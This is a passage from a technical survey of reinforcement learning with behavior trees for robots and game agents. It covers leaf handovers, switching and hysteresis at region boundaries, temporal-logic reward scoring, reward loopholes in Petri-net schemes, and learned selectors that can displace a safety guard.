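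Let μᵢ be the distribution of starting states on which leaf i trains, and νᵢ the distribution of states in which the finished tree gives it control. Rietz and colleagues require μᵢ to lie in the leaf's operating region and point out that running the earlier controllers can generate these starting states. In their warehouse experiment, however, they trained each controller in its own environment and combined the controllers for the final test.

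Lying in the right operating region is a weak requirement. The region of *Move to goal* contains a robot at rest with a firm hold on its box, but also one that has just swerved away from the forklift with the box swinging. If a leaf's chance of success depends only on its starting state, then

success rate under νᵢ ≥ success rate under μᵢ − D,

where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For a leaf that succeeds 99% of the time in training, a distance of 0.3 lowers the guaranteed rate to 69%. The actual rate may be much better, but a test that uses only the training starts cannot show this.

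Because νᵢ depends on the other leaves, retraining one of them can make leaf i perform worse without changing leaf i. Kartašev and Ögren (2023), in *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees*, observed this in a simulation in which a ball must push a box to a goal area at the edge of a platform. The attempt fails if the ball or the box leaves the platform. The tree has two leaves. *Move To* runs while the ball is more than 2.5 box lengths from the box, and *Push* runs when it is closer. In one version, *Push* is a deliberately crude hand-written controller that goes to the far side of the box and then drives straight at it.

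As *Move To* learned to reach the box faster, the hand-written *Push* earned less and less reward, even though it had not changed, because the ball now arrived at high speed. After training, the two together succeeded in only 39.59% of 10,000 test episodes.

### Rewarding a leaf for a good handover

Kartašev and Ögren's solution is to give *Move To* a final reward that depends on how well *Push* can continue. The value v(s) of a state s is the expected return from that state onward. When *Move To* crosses the boundary into state s′, it receives

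γ v_Push(s′)

instead of a fixed reward of 1. It still loses 0.001 per step, so it has a reason to hurry, but it gains more by arriving in a position and at a speed that suit *Push*. For the hand-written *Push*, they train only a network that estimates its value and leave the controller as it is.

To see why this works, consider a single policy for the whole task. Its optimal value satisfies

v(s) = max E[r + γ v(s′)],

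where the maximum is over actions and E is the expected value over next states. For a step across the boundary, γ v(s′) is the part of the return that *Push* will collect. Ordinary separate training leaves this term out, and the new final reward puts it back. The equation has only one solution, so under the theorem's assumptions two separately trained leaves can together be as good as the best single policy. If *Push* is fixed, the result is the best possible with that *Push*.

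| *Move To* trained to | *Push* | Success rate | Average steps in successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the box quickly | Learned | 95.20% | 248 |
| Reach the box quickly | Hand-written | 39.59% | 238 |
| Arrive in a good state | Learned | 99.86% | 204 |
| Arrive in a good state | Hand-written | 96.69% | 276 |
| One policy without a tree | None | 98.76% | 192 |

With the learned *Push*, failures fell from 4.8% to 0.14%, and successful episodes became shorter. The hand-written *Push* became almost as reliable as the single policy but was slower. Only *Move To* had changed, which is strong evidence that bad handovers had caused most of the hand-written *Push*'s failures.

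The theorem assumes that an optimal policy crosses the boundary only once. Preemption by a guard would violate this. The assumption might fail even in this small task if the quickest way to move the box is to hit it hard and let it slide. The ball could then fall more than 2.5 box lengths behind, and *Move To* would take over again. In practice, *Move To* receives only an estimate of the value, which *Push* learned from the states it has visited. Training could favor boundary states where the estimate is too high, much as it favors behavior that a reward model scores too highly.

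With more than two leaves, the method works backward from the last one, because training each leaf requires the values of those that follow. This conflicts with the order in Rietz and colleagues' method, which trains earlier leaves first so that they can supply starting states for later ones. Kartašev and Ögren first train both leaves, *Move To* and *Push*, in the ordinary way, then train a new *Move To* with the values from *Push*. If the next leaf varies, they suggest averaging the values, weighted by how often each leaf follows, such as 0.3v_A + 0.7v_B. They also describe an earlier approach that leaves both controllers unchanged and trains a transition policy to run between them. This policy brings the robot to a state from which the next controller has succeeded before, but it isn't meant to make the whole task faster.

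### What happens at a boundary

Oscillation is repeated switching between the same leaves without progress. It can happen when one leaf breaks another's subgoal, as the previous section described. It can also happen at the boundary between two operating regions when the controllers push in opposite directions, sensor noise keeps changing the result of a condition, or the tree reacts late.

Sprague and Ögren (2021), in *Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, treat a tree as a differential equation whose right-hand side can jump at such a boundary. Their first example is a thermostat with temperature x and threshold T:

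dx/dt = −1 if x > T, dx/dt = +1 if x ≤ T.

The same equation describes a robot at distance x from a parked forklift. The task drives the robot toward the forklift at 1 m/s, and a safety action drives it away at 1 m/s whenever x is 3 m or less. Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, shows that an equation of this form has no ordinary solution that starts on the boundary, which here is x = 3 m. The robot would have to move away from the forklift, but as soon as it did, it would be beyond 3 m, where it has to move back.

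At the boundary, a Filippov solution allows any weighted average of the velocities on the two sides, which avoids the contradiction. Here the average can be 0, so the robot stays at exactly 3 m. This idealizes infinitely fast switching in which each controller is active half the time.

In two dimensions, the robot can also slide along the boundary. Suppose the task moves it toward the boundary at 1 m/s and sideways at 0.5 m/s, while the safety action moves it straight back at 3 m/s. If the task has control for a fraction λ of the time, the movements across the boundary cancel when λ = 3(1 − λ), which gives λ = 0.75. The robot then slides sideways at 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 m/s, which might take it around the forklift. But if the safety action moves the robot back along its line of approach, the sideways movements cancel too, and the robot gets stuck.

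Sprague and Ögren prove that each starting state has exactly one Filippov solution if the boundary is smooth, the velocities vary smoothly on each side, and at every boundary point at least one of the two velocities is directed across to the other side. The last condition excludes boundaries where both controllers push the robot away, since it could then move to either side. The robot can still get stuck, as it does in front of the forklift, where the only solution is to stay at 3 m forever. Learned parts may also fail the smoothness conditions, because many networks use piecewise linear units, which put kinks in a policy's output and in the edge of the region where a learned condition succeeds.

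Their convergence theorem excludes endless switching because it requires the state to move through the operating regions in only one direction. The thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, since each of its two regions leads to the other.

### One robot, with and without hysteresis

A real tree holds each command until the next tick, so it switches between actions at a finite rate. The table shows what the robot does under different arrangements if it starts at the upper end of each range. With hysteresis, the safety action starts at 3 m but continues until the robot is 4 m away. The last two rows ignore the time between ticks.

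| Arrangement | Distance from forklift | Switches per second |
|---|---|---|
| Tick every 0.1 s | 2.95 to 3.05 m | 10 |
| Tick every 0.01 s | 2.995 to 3.005 m | 100 |
| Tick every 0.1 s, with hysteresis | 3 to 4 m | 1 |
| Distance readings 0.5 s old | 2.5 to 3.5 m | 1 |
| Readings 0.5 s old, with hysteresis | 2.5 to 4.5 m | 0.5 |

Faster ticks keep the robot closer to 3 m but make it switch more often. Hysteresis makes the switching ten times slower, which is easier on the motors and gives each policy longer to act. The robot still doesn't get past the forklift, because the two controllers drive it in opposite directions. One of them has to change, for example by learning to drive around the forklift.

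Because of the delay, the robot moves half a meter into the area the safety action should keep it out of. Hysteresis doesn't prevent this, because it only changes where the retreat ends. The engineer has to start the retreat at 3.5 m instead, or predict the current distance from the old reading.

Noise can cause switching even if neither controller changes the distance. Suppose the forklift is parked 3.02 m away while the robot's arm places a box, and the safety action only pauses the arm. If the distance readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about 34% of them are below 3 m, and control switches about 4.5 times a second. Only about 2% of the arm's turns last ten ticks or more, so a recurrent policy that needs ten observations would hardly ever get them in one turn. Requiring a reading of 3.3 m before the arm resumes would almost eliminate the switching, but the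 arm would stay paused until the forklift left. Averaging several readings reduces the noise but adds delay.

### What the remedies cost

Hysteresis makes a robot's behavior depend on its past. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) discusses a robot that recharges when its battery falls below 10%. To stop it from switching back and forth between charging and working at 10%, the designer can add a variable that keeps it charging until the battery is full. Someone who sees the robot with its battery half full then cannot tell whether it will charge or work, even from the tree diagram, because the diagram does not show when the variable changes.

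The paper's preferred design puts a small state machine above the tree to keep the robot charging and run the tree at other times. This makes the switching rule visible, but a guard inside the tree receives no ticks while the robot charges. If a forklift can reach the charger, the check for forklifts has to sit above the state machine.

Nodes with memory also prevent switching back, since they skip finished children. Colledanchise and Ögren show that ordinary nodes can do the same with extra conditions that record what has finished. If the warehouse robot used a sequence with memory for moving, grasping, moving and placing, a noisy pressure reading would no longer make it switch back to *Grasp*. But it would also continue to the goal without the box if it actually dropped it.

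In Colledanchise and Natale's pseudocode, a sequence with memory clears its memory of finished children only when it returns Success or Failure, so the memory remains if a guard preempts the sequence partway through. The robot might lose its box while avoiding the forklift and then resume *Move to goal* as if it were still carrying the box. Clearing the memory at every interruption avoids this, but the sequence then restarts from its first child. In either case, the guard should be outside the sequence with memory, where the tree checks it at every tick.

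A minimum run time limits how often leaves can switch. *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) mentions a similar extension in games, which allows interruptions only at times the designer chooses. The 3.4 m gap between the warehouse robot and an oncoming forklift, each moving at 2 m/s, allowed 0.1 s for the robot to react. If every leaf had to run for at least 0.5 s, the robot could travel 1 m before braking and another 1 m while braking. The forklift would cover 3 m in the same 1.5 s, so the required gap would be 5 m. It is safer to let guards interrupt at any time and apply the minimum only to switches between task leaves, or to the recovery action once it has started.

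Training inside the full tree deals with unfamiliar starting states more directly. Kartašev and Ögren use a shared environment, train each leaf while it is active, and end its episode when control passes to the other leaf. Each leaf therefore starts its episodes in the states where the rest of the tree leaves it, including states that follow interruptions if the training environment contains their causes. This does not reduce reactivity, because the finished tree can still switch leaves at every tick.

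This can lengthen training and reduce the coverage of starting states. If each of three earlier leaves succeeds half of the time, the fourth starts in only one run in eight. Its starting states also change as the others learn, so awkward states that were common early in training may become rare later. An engineer can keep some of those states in the training data, along with random starts from the rest of the operating region. On a real robot, the guards have to work before such training begins, because the unfinished policies will rely on them often. A later change to any leaf or threshold can shift the starting states again, so the engineer should retest the leaves that receive control from it, even if their code has not changed.

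## Using the whole tree as the reward

A policy trained on one leaf's success condition learns nothing about the rest of the tree unless the engineer adds penalties, masks or the next leaf's values. The engineer can instead score complete runs against the whole tree and train a single policy on that score. The score comes from a temporal behavior tree, which Schirmer, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Temporal Behavior Trees* to analyze recorded drone flights.

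### How the nodes judge a run

The formulas at the leaves are in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measured quantities over time, such as "always more than 3 m from the forklift". The inner nodes determine which part of the run each formula applies to.

| Node | In a tree that controls | In a temporal behavior tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Ticks children in order and rechecks earlier ones at every tick | Holds if some way of cutting the run into consecutive parts satisfies each child in turn |
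| Fallback | Ticks a child only when all earlier ones fail | Holds if any child holds on some final part of the run, whatever the order of the children |
| Parallel | Ticks all children and needs M successes | Holds if at least M children hold on the whole run |

These rules can count one visit as several. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of "eventually p, then eventually p". A single visit to p satisfies this if it lasts at least two steps, because the cut can fall in the middle of the visit. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner add a node for repetition and suggest using it for "reach A 5 times". By the same reasoning, a robot that stays at A for five steps has reached it five times. Repeating "reach A, then leave A" would prevent this.

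A fallback can also weaken a safety requirement. If "always safe" is one of its children, the run only has to be safe during some final part, which may be just the last step. The designer should put safety requirements in a parallel node above the fallback.

### A robustness score by hand

A leaf's basic measurement is a margin, which is positive when the condition holds. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its part of the run, and "always" takes the smallest. A sequence considers every way to split its part of the run between its two children, takes the lower of their scores for each split, and keeps the highest result. A parallel node takes the M-th highest score among its children.

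Suppose a robot must come within 0.5 m of a shelf and then within 0.5 m of a goal, always staying more than 3 m from the forklift. The tree is a parallel node with M = 2 whose children are the sequence and the safety leaf. The table shows the margins in meters, recorded once a second, and the score of the run up to each step.

| Step | Shelf | Goal | Forklift | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
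| 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −1.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

For the full run, a cut after step 1 gives the sequence a score of −1.5, because the robot has not yet reached the shelf. A cut after step 2 gives the lower of 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.3, and later cuts do no better. The smallest forklift margin is 0.2, so the tree's score is also 0.2. The run satisfies the specification, but only by 20 cm. (A single step is too short to cut in two, and Krsmanović and Finkbeiner set the score to 0 in that case.)

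The score is the minimum of different margins, so it depends on their units. If the forklift margin were measured in centimeters, it would be 20, and the score would rise to 0.3 even though the robot behaved the same way. Designers therefore have to scale the margins to make them comparable.

The calculation also produces a trace segmentation, which assigns each subtree the part of the run used to evaluate it. Schirmer and colleagues applied this to flights by 13 people who each tried 25 times to steer a simulated drone through six waypoints. Most completed the first leg, but few completed the second, which had an obstacle next to the waypoint. A single score for the whole flight would not have shown where they went wrong.

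Exact scoring takes time proportional to the cube of the run's length. For drone landings with more than 22,000 recorded entries each, scoring took about 29 seconds when the software kept every 25th entry and 4 seconds when it kept every 50th. Training requires a new score at every step, so scoring time limits episode length.

### Rewarding changes in the score

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner reward the policy for improving the score of the run so far. If Φₜ is the score up to step t, the main reward is

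α(γₛΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

where α sets the scale and γₛ is a discount factor. With both equal to 1, the robot in the example receives −2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. These add up to 0.2, the score of the full run.

This reward disappears after a safety violation. If the forklift margin at step 3 had been −0.4, the score would have been −0.4 at both step 4 and step 5, and the robot would have received no reward for reaching the goal. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty at every step on which a safety condition is broken, proportional to the size of the violation. This gives the robot an incentive to return to safety even though the run can no longer satisfy the tree.

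The penalty covers every safety leaf from the start of the run, including leaves that come later in a sequence. A tree for "fetch the box from the aisle, then stay out of the aisle" would penalize the robot for entering the aisle to fetch the box.

A parallel node causes a similar problem, because only the child with the M-th highest score affects the result. Another term rewards progress on the other children. It was switched off in the main experiments because it applied only to parallel nodes without safety leaves, and in both tasks with a parallel node, that node had a safety leaf. Switching the term on raised the success rates slightly, but by less than the experiments could reliably detect.

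The tree also supplies a curriculum, an order for learning the parts of the task. Each leaf becomes a stage. In a sequence, the second child's stages become available once the policy has learned the first child's. A parallel node adds a joint stage that becomes available once the policy has learned M of the node's children. The same policy trains through all the stages, moving on when its average score over 80 episodes exceeds 0.05 or when it satisfies the stage's formula in 80% of those episodes. After the last stage, it trains on the whole tree. If progress stalls, segmentation identifies a weak leaf and training briefly returns to it.

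### What the experiments found

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner trained each method 20 times on each task, for 2 million steps. The table shows the share of test episodes that satisfied the specification. Plain robustness shaping uses a dense reward based on the score but has no curriculum. In the reach-avoid tasks, the agent must reach a target without getting too close to obstacles or hazards.

| Task | Tree reward and curriculum | Plain robustness shaping | Reward only on completion |
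|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, then blue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Grid: red, then blue, three times | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Grid: reach-avoid | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Continuous navigation: reach-avoid | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

A dense score was enough for the tasks without hazards. The difference between 0.85 and 0.74 is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between 0.64 and 0 is far too large for that.

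The curriculum accounts for only part of the larger difference. In continuous navigation, the full reward without a curriculum reached 0.37, while the curriculum without the safety penalty reached 0. The result also varied widely between training runs. Of the 20 policies, 8 satisfied the specification at least 90% of the time and 2 never satisfied it.

Segmentation showed that avoiding hazards was the most common weak point in all 12 less successful policies. But the mechanism that returns training to a weak leaf excludes safety leaves, which may be why removing it lowered the rate only from 0.64 to 0.60.

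### From a high return to a satisfied specification

Let U be the discounted final score, multiplied by α, plus the safety penalties. U is never positive for a run that violates the specification. If U* is the highest value any run can reach, and is positive, then

P(specification satisfied) ≥ E[U]/U*.

For example, if the highest possible value is 1, a policy that averages 0.6 satisfies the specification in at least 60% of runs. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also prove that, in environments without randomness, a policy that maximizes the expected return always satisfies the specification if there are finitely many actions and every starting state allows a run with positive U.

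In a random environment, the policy with the highest return may not be the most reliable one. Suppose one policy succeeds 70% of the time with a margin of 1 and narrowly fails the rest of the time, while another always succeeds with a margin of 0.5. Their average scores are about 0.7 and 0.5, so training favors the policy that fails in 30% of runs. It would favor the other only if those failures averaged below −0.67. Capping the score at 0.5 would reverse the order, to 0.35 and 0.5, but training would then no longer reward margins above 0.5.

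The stronger result also assumes that the policy can use everything it needs to know about the run so far. In the grid tasks, the agent observes only its position, so if it must pass through the same corridor before and after visiting the shelf, it cannot tell which way to go.

The successful experiments also did not maximize the return that the theory describes. Maximizing it would require γₛ to equal the learning algorithm's discount factor, but γₛ was 1 and the algorithm used 0.995. When Krsmanović and Finkbeiner set both to 0.995, the satisfaction rate in continuous navigation fell from 0.64 to 0. This may be because after 300 steps the final score is discounted to 22% of its value, while early safety penalties count almost in full. The bound still holds for any policy, but training with unequal discount factors does not maximize the quantity in it.

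### Paying out through a Petri net

Schmeil and colleagues supply the missing memory by translating the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to record progress. A small automaton monitors each leaf's formula and returns true, false or undecided. When a leaf becomes true, its token moves on and the policy receives a reward. The policy's observation includes the token positions, which show which parts of the task are finished. A single automaton for ten independent subtasks would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record every combination of finished and unfinished subtasks, while the net needs a few places for each subtask.

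The designer can choose how to divide the reward. If each sequence splits its reward equally, "a, then b, then c" pays a third for each step. Grouping a and b in an inner sequence changes the shares to a quarter, a quarter and a half, although the same runs satisfy both trees. (The rule that the paper prints for this example pays nothing for the first step, which contradicts the equal shares in its text.)

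Schmeil and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a set of simulated room puzzles. The easiest task is to unlock a door with a key, and the hardest is a maze with keys hidden in boxes and obstacles in front of the doors. Rewards from the tree let the agent learn tasks that it did not learn with the standard reward. Making the rewards larger toward the end of the task improved results slightly in the mazes. The agent could still learn to some extent when the net gave a reward only for completing the whole tree, though results varied widely over the five training runs. This suggests that observing the tokens helps by itself. The designer had also supplied much of the solution, since the trees list steps such as finding the key, holding it and moving the obstacle.

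### A completed net after a broken rule

When a leaf's formula becomes false, the net charges a small penalty and resets the leaf so that the agent can try again. Schmeil and colleagues print a theorem that the net completes exactly when the run satisfies the tree, and then refute it with a counterexample. The tree is the single leaf "always a", and a holds at every step of a five-step run except the third:

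a, a, not a, a, a.

The run violates the formula at step 3. But the reset erases the automaton's record of this violation, and the automaton detects none in the last two steps. According to Schmeil and colleagues, the token then reaches the end of the net.

Strictly, their automaton could never return true for "always a" during a run, because a later step might still violate it. The example therefore needs an extra rule that accepts an undecided leaf when the run ends. A leaf from their MiniGrid trees shows the problem without needing that rule. It requires the agent to hold the key until it faces the door. If the agent drops the key on the way, the formula becomes false, and the leaf keeps resetting while the agent walks on without it. When the agent faces the door, the formula is immediately true, because there is no earlier step since the last reset at which the agent had to hold the key.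 The net gives the reward for this leaf, although the agent still cannot unlock the door.

The penalty may be too small to discourage such behavior. In the experiments it was 1% of the reward for success, or 0.005 for a leaf worth 0.5. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.9 divided by the step limit, which is 0.003 for a limit of 300. Breaking a rule once therefore increases the total reward if it saves two steps overall.

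The equivalence does hold if no leaf's formula becomes false during the run. A formula such as "eventually a" cannot become false. For a safety requirement, the designer should either end the episode at a violation or record the violation permanently, so that a reset cannot erase it.

### Rewards from repaired demonstrations and automata

A tree can also be used to correct demonstrations before a policy learns from them. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) start with 50 demonstrations, some of which break the specification. They use the method of *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (2025) to look for the smallest change that makes each faulty path satisfy the tree while staying within what an approximate motion model allows. Finding the best repair can be very slow because it involves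 choices such as which two of three goals to visit and when. They therefore usually fix these choices first, picking the options closest to being satisfied, and then solve the easier problem that remains.

The policy then learns from the tree's robustness score and from a second reward for moving closer to the repaired paths, with a penalty for straying too far from them. The second reward depends only on position, so it can also be used for a robot that steers differently from the motion model.

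In a simulated task with two robots and two goals, this method and an expert-designed reward both succeeded in all 100 test episodes, but the robots trained with repaired paths had a 47% lower cost rate from obstacles. With one robot, the two methods had similar costs. Repair may not have caused the improvement, because the method also replaced the expert's reward with the robustness score. A test with unrepaired demonstrations would help separate the two effects. Obstacles and goals moved between episodes, so a path safe in one layout could lead through an obstacle in another, as Puranic and colleagues acknowledge.

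*BT2Automata* (Matheu, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) translates a tree into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The automata track the active leaf, and the policy's reward is that leaf's robustness score so far. A simulated arm trained this way moved a cube to its target in all 100 test trials, but the experiment did not compare the method with any other. The condition for grasping tested only whether the gripper had closed, so an empty gripper would satisfy it. The last leaf tested the cube's position, so an arm with an empty gripper could satisfy that leaf only by pushing the cube to its target.

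The translation can also change the task. Matheu and colleagues define a fallback as satisfied when any child holds on a final part of the run, but their automaton starts the second child only after the first fails. Suppose the children are "reach A within 10 seconds" and "reach B within 10 seconds". A robot that visits B after 3 seconds and never visits A satisfies the definition. The automaton waits 10 seconds for A and then requires another visit to B, so it rejects the same run.

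### No tree in control after training

In all these methods, the tree influences what the policy learns but does not restrict what it does after training. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner say their method decomposes the reward and the training schedule, "not the deployed policy". At a satisfaction rate of 0.85 in the grid task with obstacles, about one run in seven violates the specification, and the tree does not prevent these violations. The engineer also can no longer replace one leaf, because a single network has learned the whole task.

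The temporal tree could keep running as a monitor, but its overall score is a poor warning signal. In the shelf example, the forklift margin fell from 2.0 m to 0.2 m between steps 2 and 3, while the overall score improved from −2.0 to −1.0 because the robot moved closer to its goal. A monitor would have to check the safety leaf's score separately, and even that score becomes negative only once the forklift is within 3 m, which may be too late to stop.

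Schmeil and colleagues plan to turn such monitors into shields. Until then, an engineer can make the trained policy the task leaf of a controlling tree, behind an ordinary safety guard, and keep the guard active during training too. If the policy observes a Petri net, the net has to keep updating while the guard is in control. Otherwise, the policy may resume with an outdated record of which subtasks it has finished.

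## Learning which branch to run

An engineer can keep the leaves separate and train only the choice between them. In a fallback, this means replacing the fixed order of the children with a learned one. With two children, the order matters only in states where neither fails, because if one fails, the fallback runs the other in either order. For example, a learned order can decide whether a game character eats or hides when it could do either.

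### What the early designs learned

*QL-BT* (Dey and Child, 2013) learned the order of each node's children as well as the conditions in front of each action. The simulation had 100 prey animals and 20 predators. Each prey agent perceived five quantities, such as its health and the distance to the nearest predator, at four levels each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 states. Q-learning filled a table with a value Q(s, a) for each of eight actions in each state by repeatedly moving that value toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For each action, the method then took the states with positive values and stored the half with the highest values in a condition that succeeds only in those states. Finally, it sorted the children of each node by the highest Q-value each had in any state.

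With the learned tree, an average of 47 prey agents ended a trial in a safe zone, compared with 27 for the hand-written tree, and slightly more survived. The experiment changed the conditions and the order together, so it does not show how much the order contributed. Sorting by the highest value can also make the tree choose the worse action. If hiding is worth 15 in one rare state and 1 elsewhere, while eating is always worth 10, the tree hides wherever both conditions succeed, even where eating is worth more.

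A choice that depends on the current state avoids this. Pereira and Engel tested their learning composite node at the root of a firefighting agent's tree, where it chose between saving a victim, putting out a fire and changing rooms. The node observed only whether there was a victim and whether there was a fire, so it had 12 values to learn. It chose correctly in 97.4% of the cases that called for saving a victim and 99.1% of the others, including its early trial and error. In a simpler version of the task, a tree with the designer's order was right every time, so learning the order could only add mistakes.

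In *A Reinforcement Learning Behavior Tree Framework for Game AI*, Fu, Qin and Yin (2016) report that their agent beat two default opponents in the game platform Raven. The agent's fallbacks run the child with the highest Q-value, according to a survey by Iovino and colleagues. The survey also describes a 2017 method by Zhang and colleagues that turns Q-values into new conditions in the fallbacks the designer has marked for improvement.

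Zhang and colleagues found the values with MAXQ, a method that Thomas Dietterich developed for tasks made up of subtasks. It splits the value of choosing child a in task i into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

V is the expected reward while the child runs, and C is the expected reward from when the child finishes until the parent task ends. Suppose a robot loses one point per tick. Grasping a box takes 30 ticks and leaves the robot 200 ticks from finishing the parent task, so *Grasp* has a value of −30 − 200 = −230. Asking the staff to hand over the box takes 150 ticks but leaves only 60, for a value of −210, so the robot should ask. Several parents can share the same V, so if a tree uses one leaf in two places, as the warehouse tree does with *Move*, the robot only has to learn that leaf's V once.

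Hannaford, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation Results on Selector Adaptation in Behavior Trees*, estimated only how often each child succeeds. If the attempts are independent and child i succeeds with probability pᵢ, a fallback succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

whatever the order. The order affects only the number of attempts, which for three children averages 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

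Their simulated robot had three ways of stepping, each of which worked 80% of the time on its own type of terrain and 10% of the time on the other two. Trying the right one first takes 1.38 attempts on average, and trying it last takes 2.71. On a course of 216 steps, a fixed order needed 577 attempts. Sorting the three by their success rate on the sensed terrain reduced this to 358, almost exactly what the formula gives for known probabilities. A greedy version tried only the top-ranked way of stepping. It needed 490 attempts when it started untrained, because it rarely tried the others, but only 284 when it began with 25 steps of ordinary sorting.

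The learned order did worse than the fixed order in one version of a second task, in which a robot could walk to a fire or fly there at a cost of 350. When allowed 150 steps, the robot always reached the fire on foot under the fixed order, at an average total cost of 245. With the selector that used sensed success rates, it flew in all 1,000 trials, at an average total cost of 376. The learned estimate of walking's success rate was probably too low, since walking never failed under the fixed order.

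A selector of this kind is close to a contextual bandit, which learns only from the immediate outcome of each choice, as if the discount factor γ were 0. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists bandits among the current ways to choose between behaviors, alongside Q-learning and policy gradients. Bandits are better suited to choosing steps on uneven ground than to making choices with delayed consequences, such as which grasp will make the rest of a delivery easier.

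### Later selectors

Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks in *Mixed Deep Reinforcement Learning-behavior Tree for Intelligent Agents Design* (2021). Their learning fallback outputs a complete order of its children, so it can try the others if the first one fails. But it has to choose among more options, since five children can be ordered in 120 ways.

More recently, researchers seem to favor learning the leaves and setting their order by hand. In *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games*, Liu, Cann and colleagues (2025) trained five skills for a shooter character, including hiding, fleeing and fighting, and used a fixed tree to choose among them. Against an aggressive opponent, the character won 53% of matches. A single network trained for the whole game won 41%, although it had 40 million training steps and the five skills together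 had 30 million. The same tree with hand-written leaves won 59%, so the experiment is better evidence for dividing the task into skills than for learning those skills.

Outside behavior trees, *APC-RL* (2026) chooses among policies without training a selector. It estimates the value Vᵢ of each policy in the current state and runs policy i with probability proportional to exp(Vᵢ/η), where a smaller η more strongly favors the policy with the highest estimated value. This worked substantially better than a trained selector. A selector that learns at the same time as the policies has to choose among options that keep changing.

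A selector also cannot make up for a gap that its policies share. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) uses its tree to reward a simulated network attacker, not to select policies. But one of the defenders it tests uses a hand-written rule to choose between two learned policies, each trained against one known attacker. Neither known attacker ever disrupted the main server against this defender. A newly trained attacker disrupted it in 66% of time steps, but never did so against a defender that used a single neural network. Once the attacker had new actions, it did about equally well against both defenders. The test does not separate the selection rule's mistakes from those of the two policies.

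### Trees as options

Pereira and Engel justify their learning nodes with options, the standard way to describe long-running behaviors in hierarchical reinforcement learning. An option consists of

- a set I of states in which it may start,
- a policy μ, which picks actions or other options while it runs,
- a function β(s), the probability that it stops on reaching state s.

They prove that a behavior tree with core nodes is a special case of options, by matching the parts one by one. A node can receive a tick in any state, so the initiation set I is the whole state space. The node's type determines the termination condition β. A fallback, for example, stops when one child succeeds or all have failed. For an ordinary inner node, the policy μ is the fixed rule for ticking its children, and leaves count as primitive options. A learning composite node is then an option whose μ has yet to be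 learned. It stops when the chosen child returns Success or Failure.

Pereira and Engel's proof does not fit the parallel node, although they count it as a core node, because a parallel node ticks all its children at once, while an option's policy picks one. The theorem can include the parallel node only if each combination of simultaneous actions counts as a single option.

Re-ticking is a larger problem. An ordinary option keeps control until its termination condition β stops it. Suppose *Move to goal* has two seconds left when a forklift appears 8 m ahead, and the robot and forklift are each moving toward the other at 2 m/s. If the robot can't choose again until the option ends, they will collide. A tree reconsiders at the next tick, when *Move to goal* has neither succeeded nor failed and so, by Pereira and Engel's definition, should still be running. Iovino and colleagues similarly point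 out that a tree ticked only when a behavior ends could not react to a fire alarm. Fallback nodes also differ in whether they reconsider earlier children at each tick. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes software in which an ordinary fallback resumes the child that was running, and only a "reactive" one starts again from its first child.

The correspondence holds again if interruption counts as termination. If the nodes have no memory, leaf i controls the robot exactly when the state is in its operating region Ωᵢ. The leaf is therefore an option that can start anywhere in Ωᵢ and has termination probability β(s) = 0 inside Ωᵢ and 1 outside. But Ωᵢ depends on the nodes that come before the leaf. If an engineer adds a guard, every later option terminates in different states, and the Q-values learned for those options are out of date.

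### Choosing again at every tick

A learned selector could also choose again at every tick, but this makes exploration difficult. Dey and Child's agents chose at random 30% of the time while training. A selector with five children that explored at that rate on every tick would stay with its preferred child with probability 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76. It would finish a 20-tick action without switching only 0.4% of the time, so it would learn very little about what the action achieves.

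*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) gives a rule that commits to an option but can still stop it early. If o⁻ is the current option and π_H the learned choice, the probability of running option o at the next step is

β(s, o⁻) π_H(o | o⁻, s) + (1 − β(s, o⁻)) · 1[o = o⁻],

where the last factor is 1 if o is the current option and 0 otherwise. If β is 1 whenever the option ends or a guard takes over, the robot finishes what it started except in an emergency.

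The training data have to follow the same rule. Li and colleagues' printed algorithm draws a new order for the children at every tick but stores a training example only if no child returned Running. The policy can therefore switch children halfway through an action without the switch appearing in the data.

Interruptions also affect the values. For an option that lasts τ ticks, Q-learning moves the estimate toward

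r + γ^τ max Q(s′, o′),

where r is the discounted reward collected in that time. Suppose a guard interrupts the option after 50 ticks and keeps control for 100, and the selector's next choice is worth 100 points. With γ = 0.99, those points are worth 22 after 150 ticks. If the software leaves out the guard's time, it credits the option with 61, so options that run into the guard look almost three times as good as they should. Pereira and Engel write that higher-priority behaviors can interrupt learning nodes "without problem", but this requires τ and r to include the interruption.

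### How a learned order can remove a guard

A guard works because it comes first. Suppose it is a child of a fallback and returns Running in a danger set U. In first place it controls all of U, but behind the task it controls only

U ∩ F_task,

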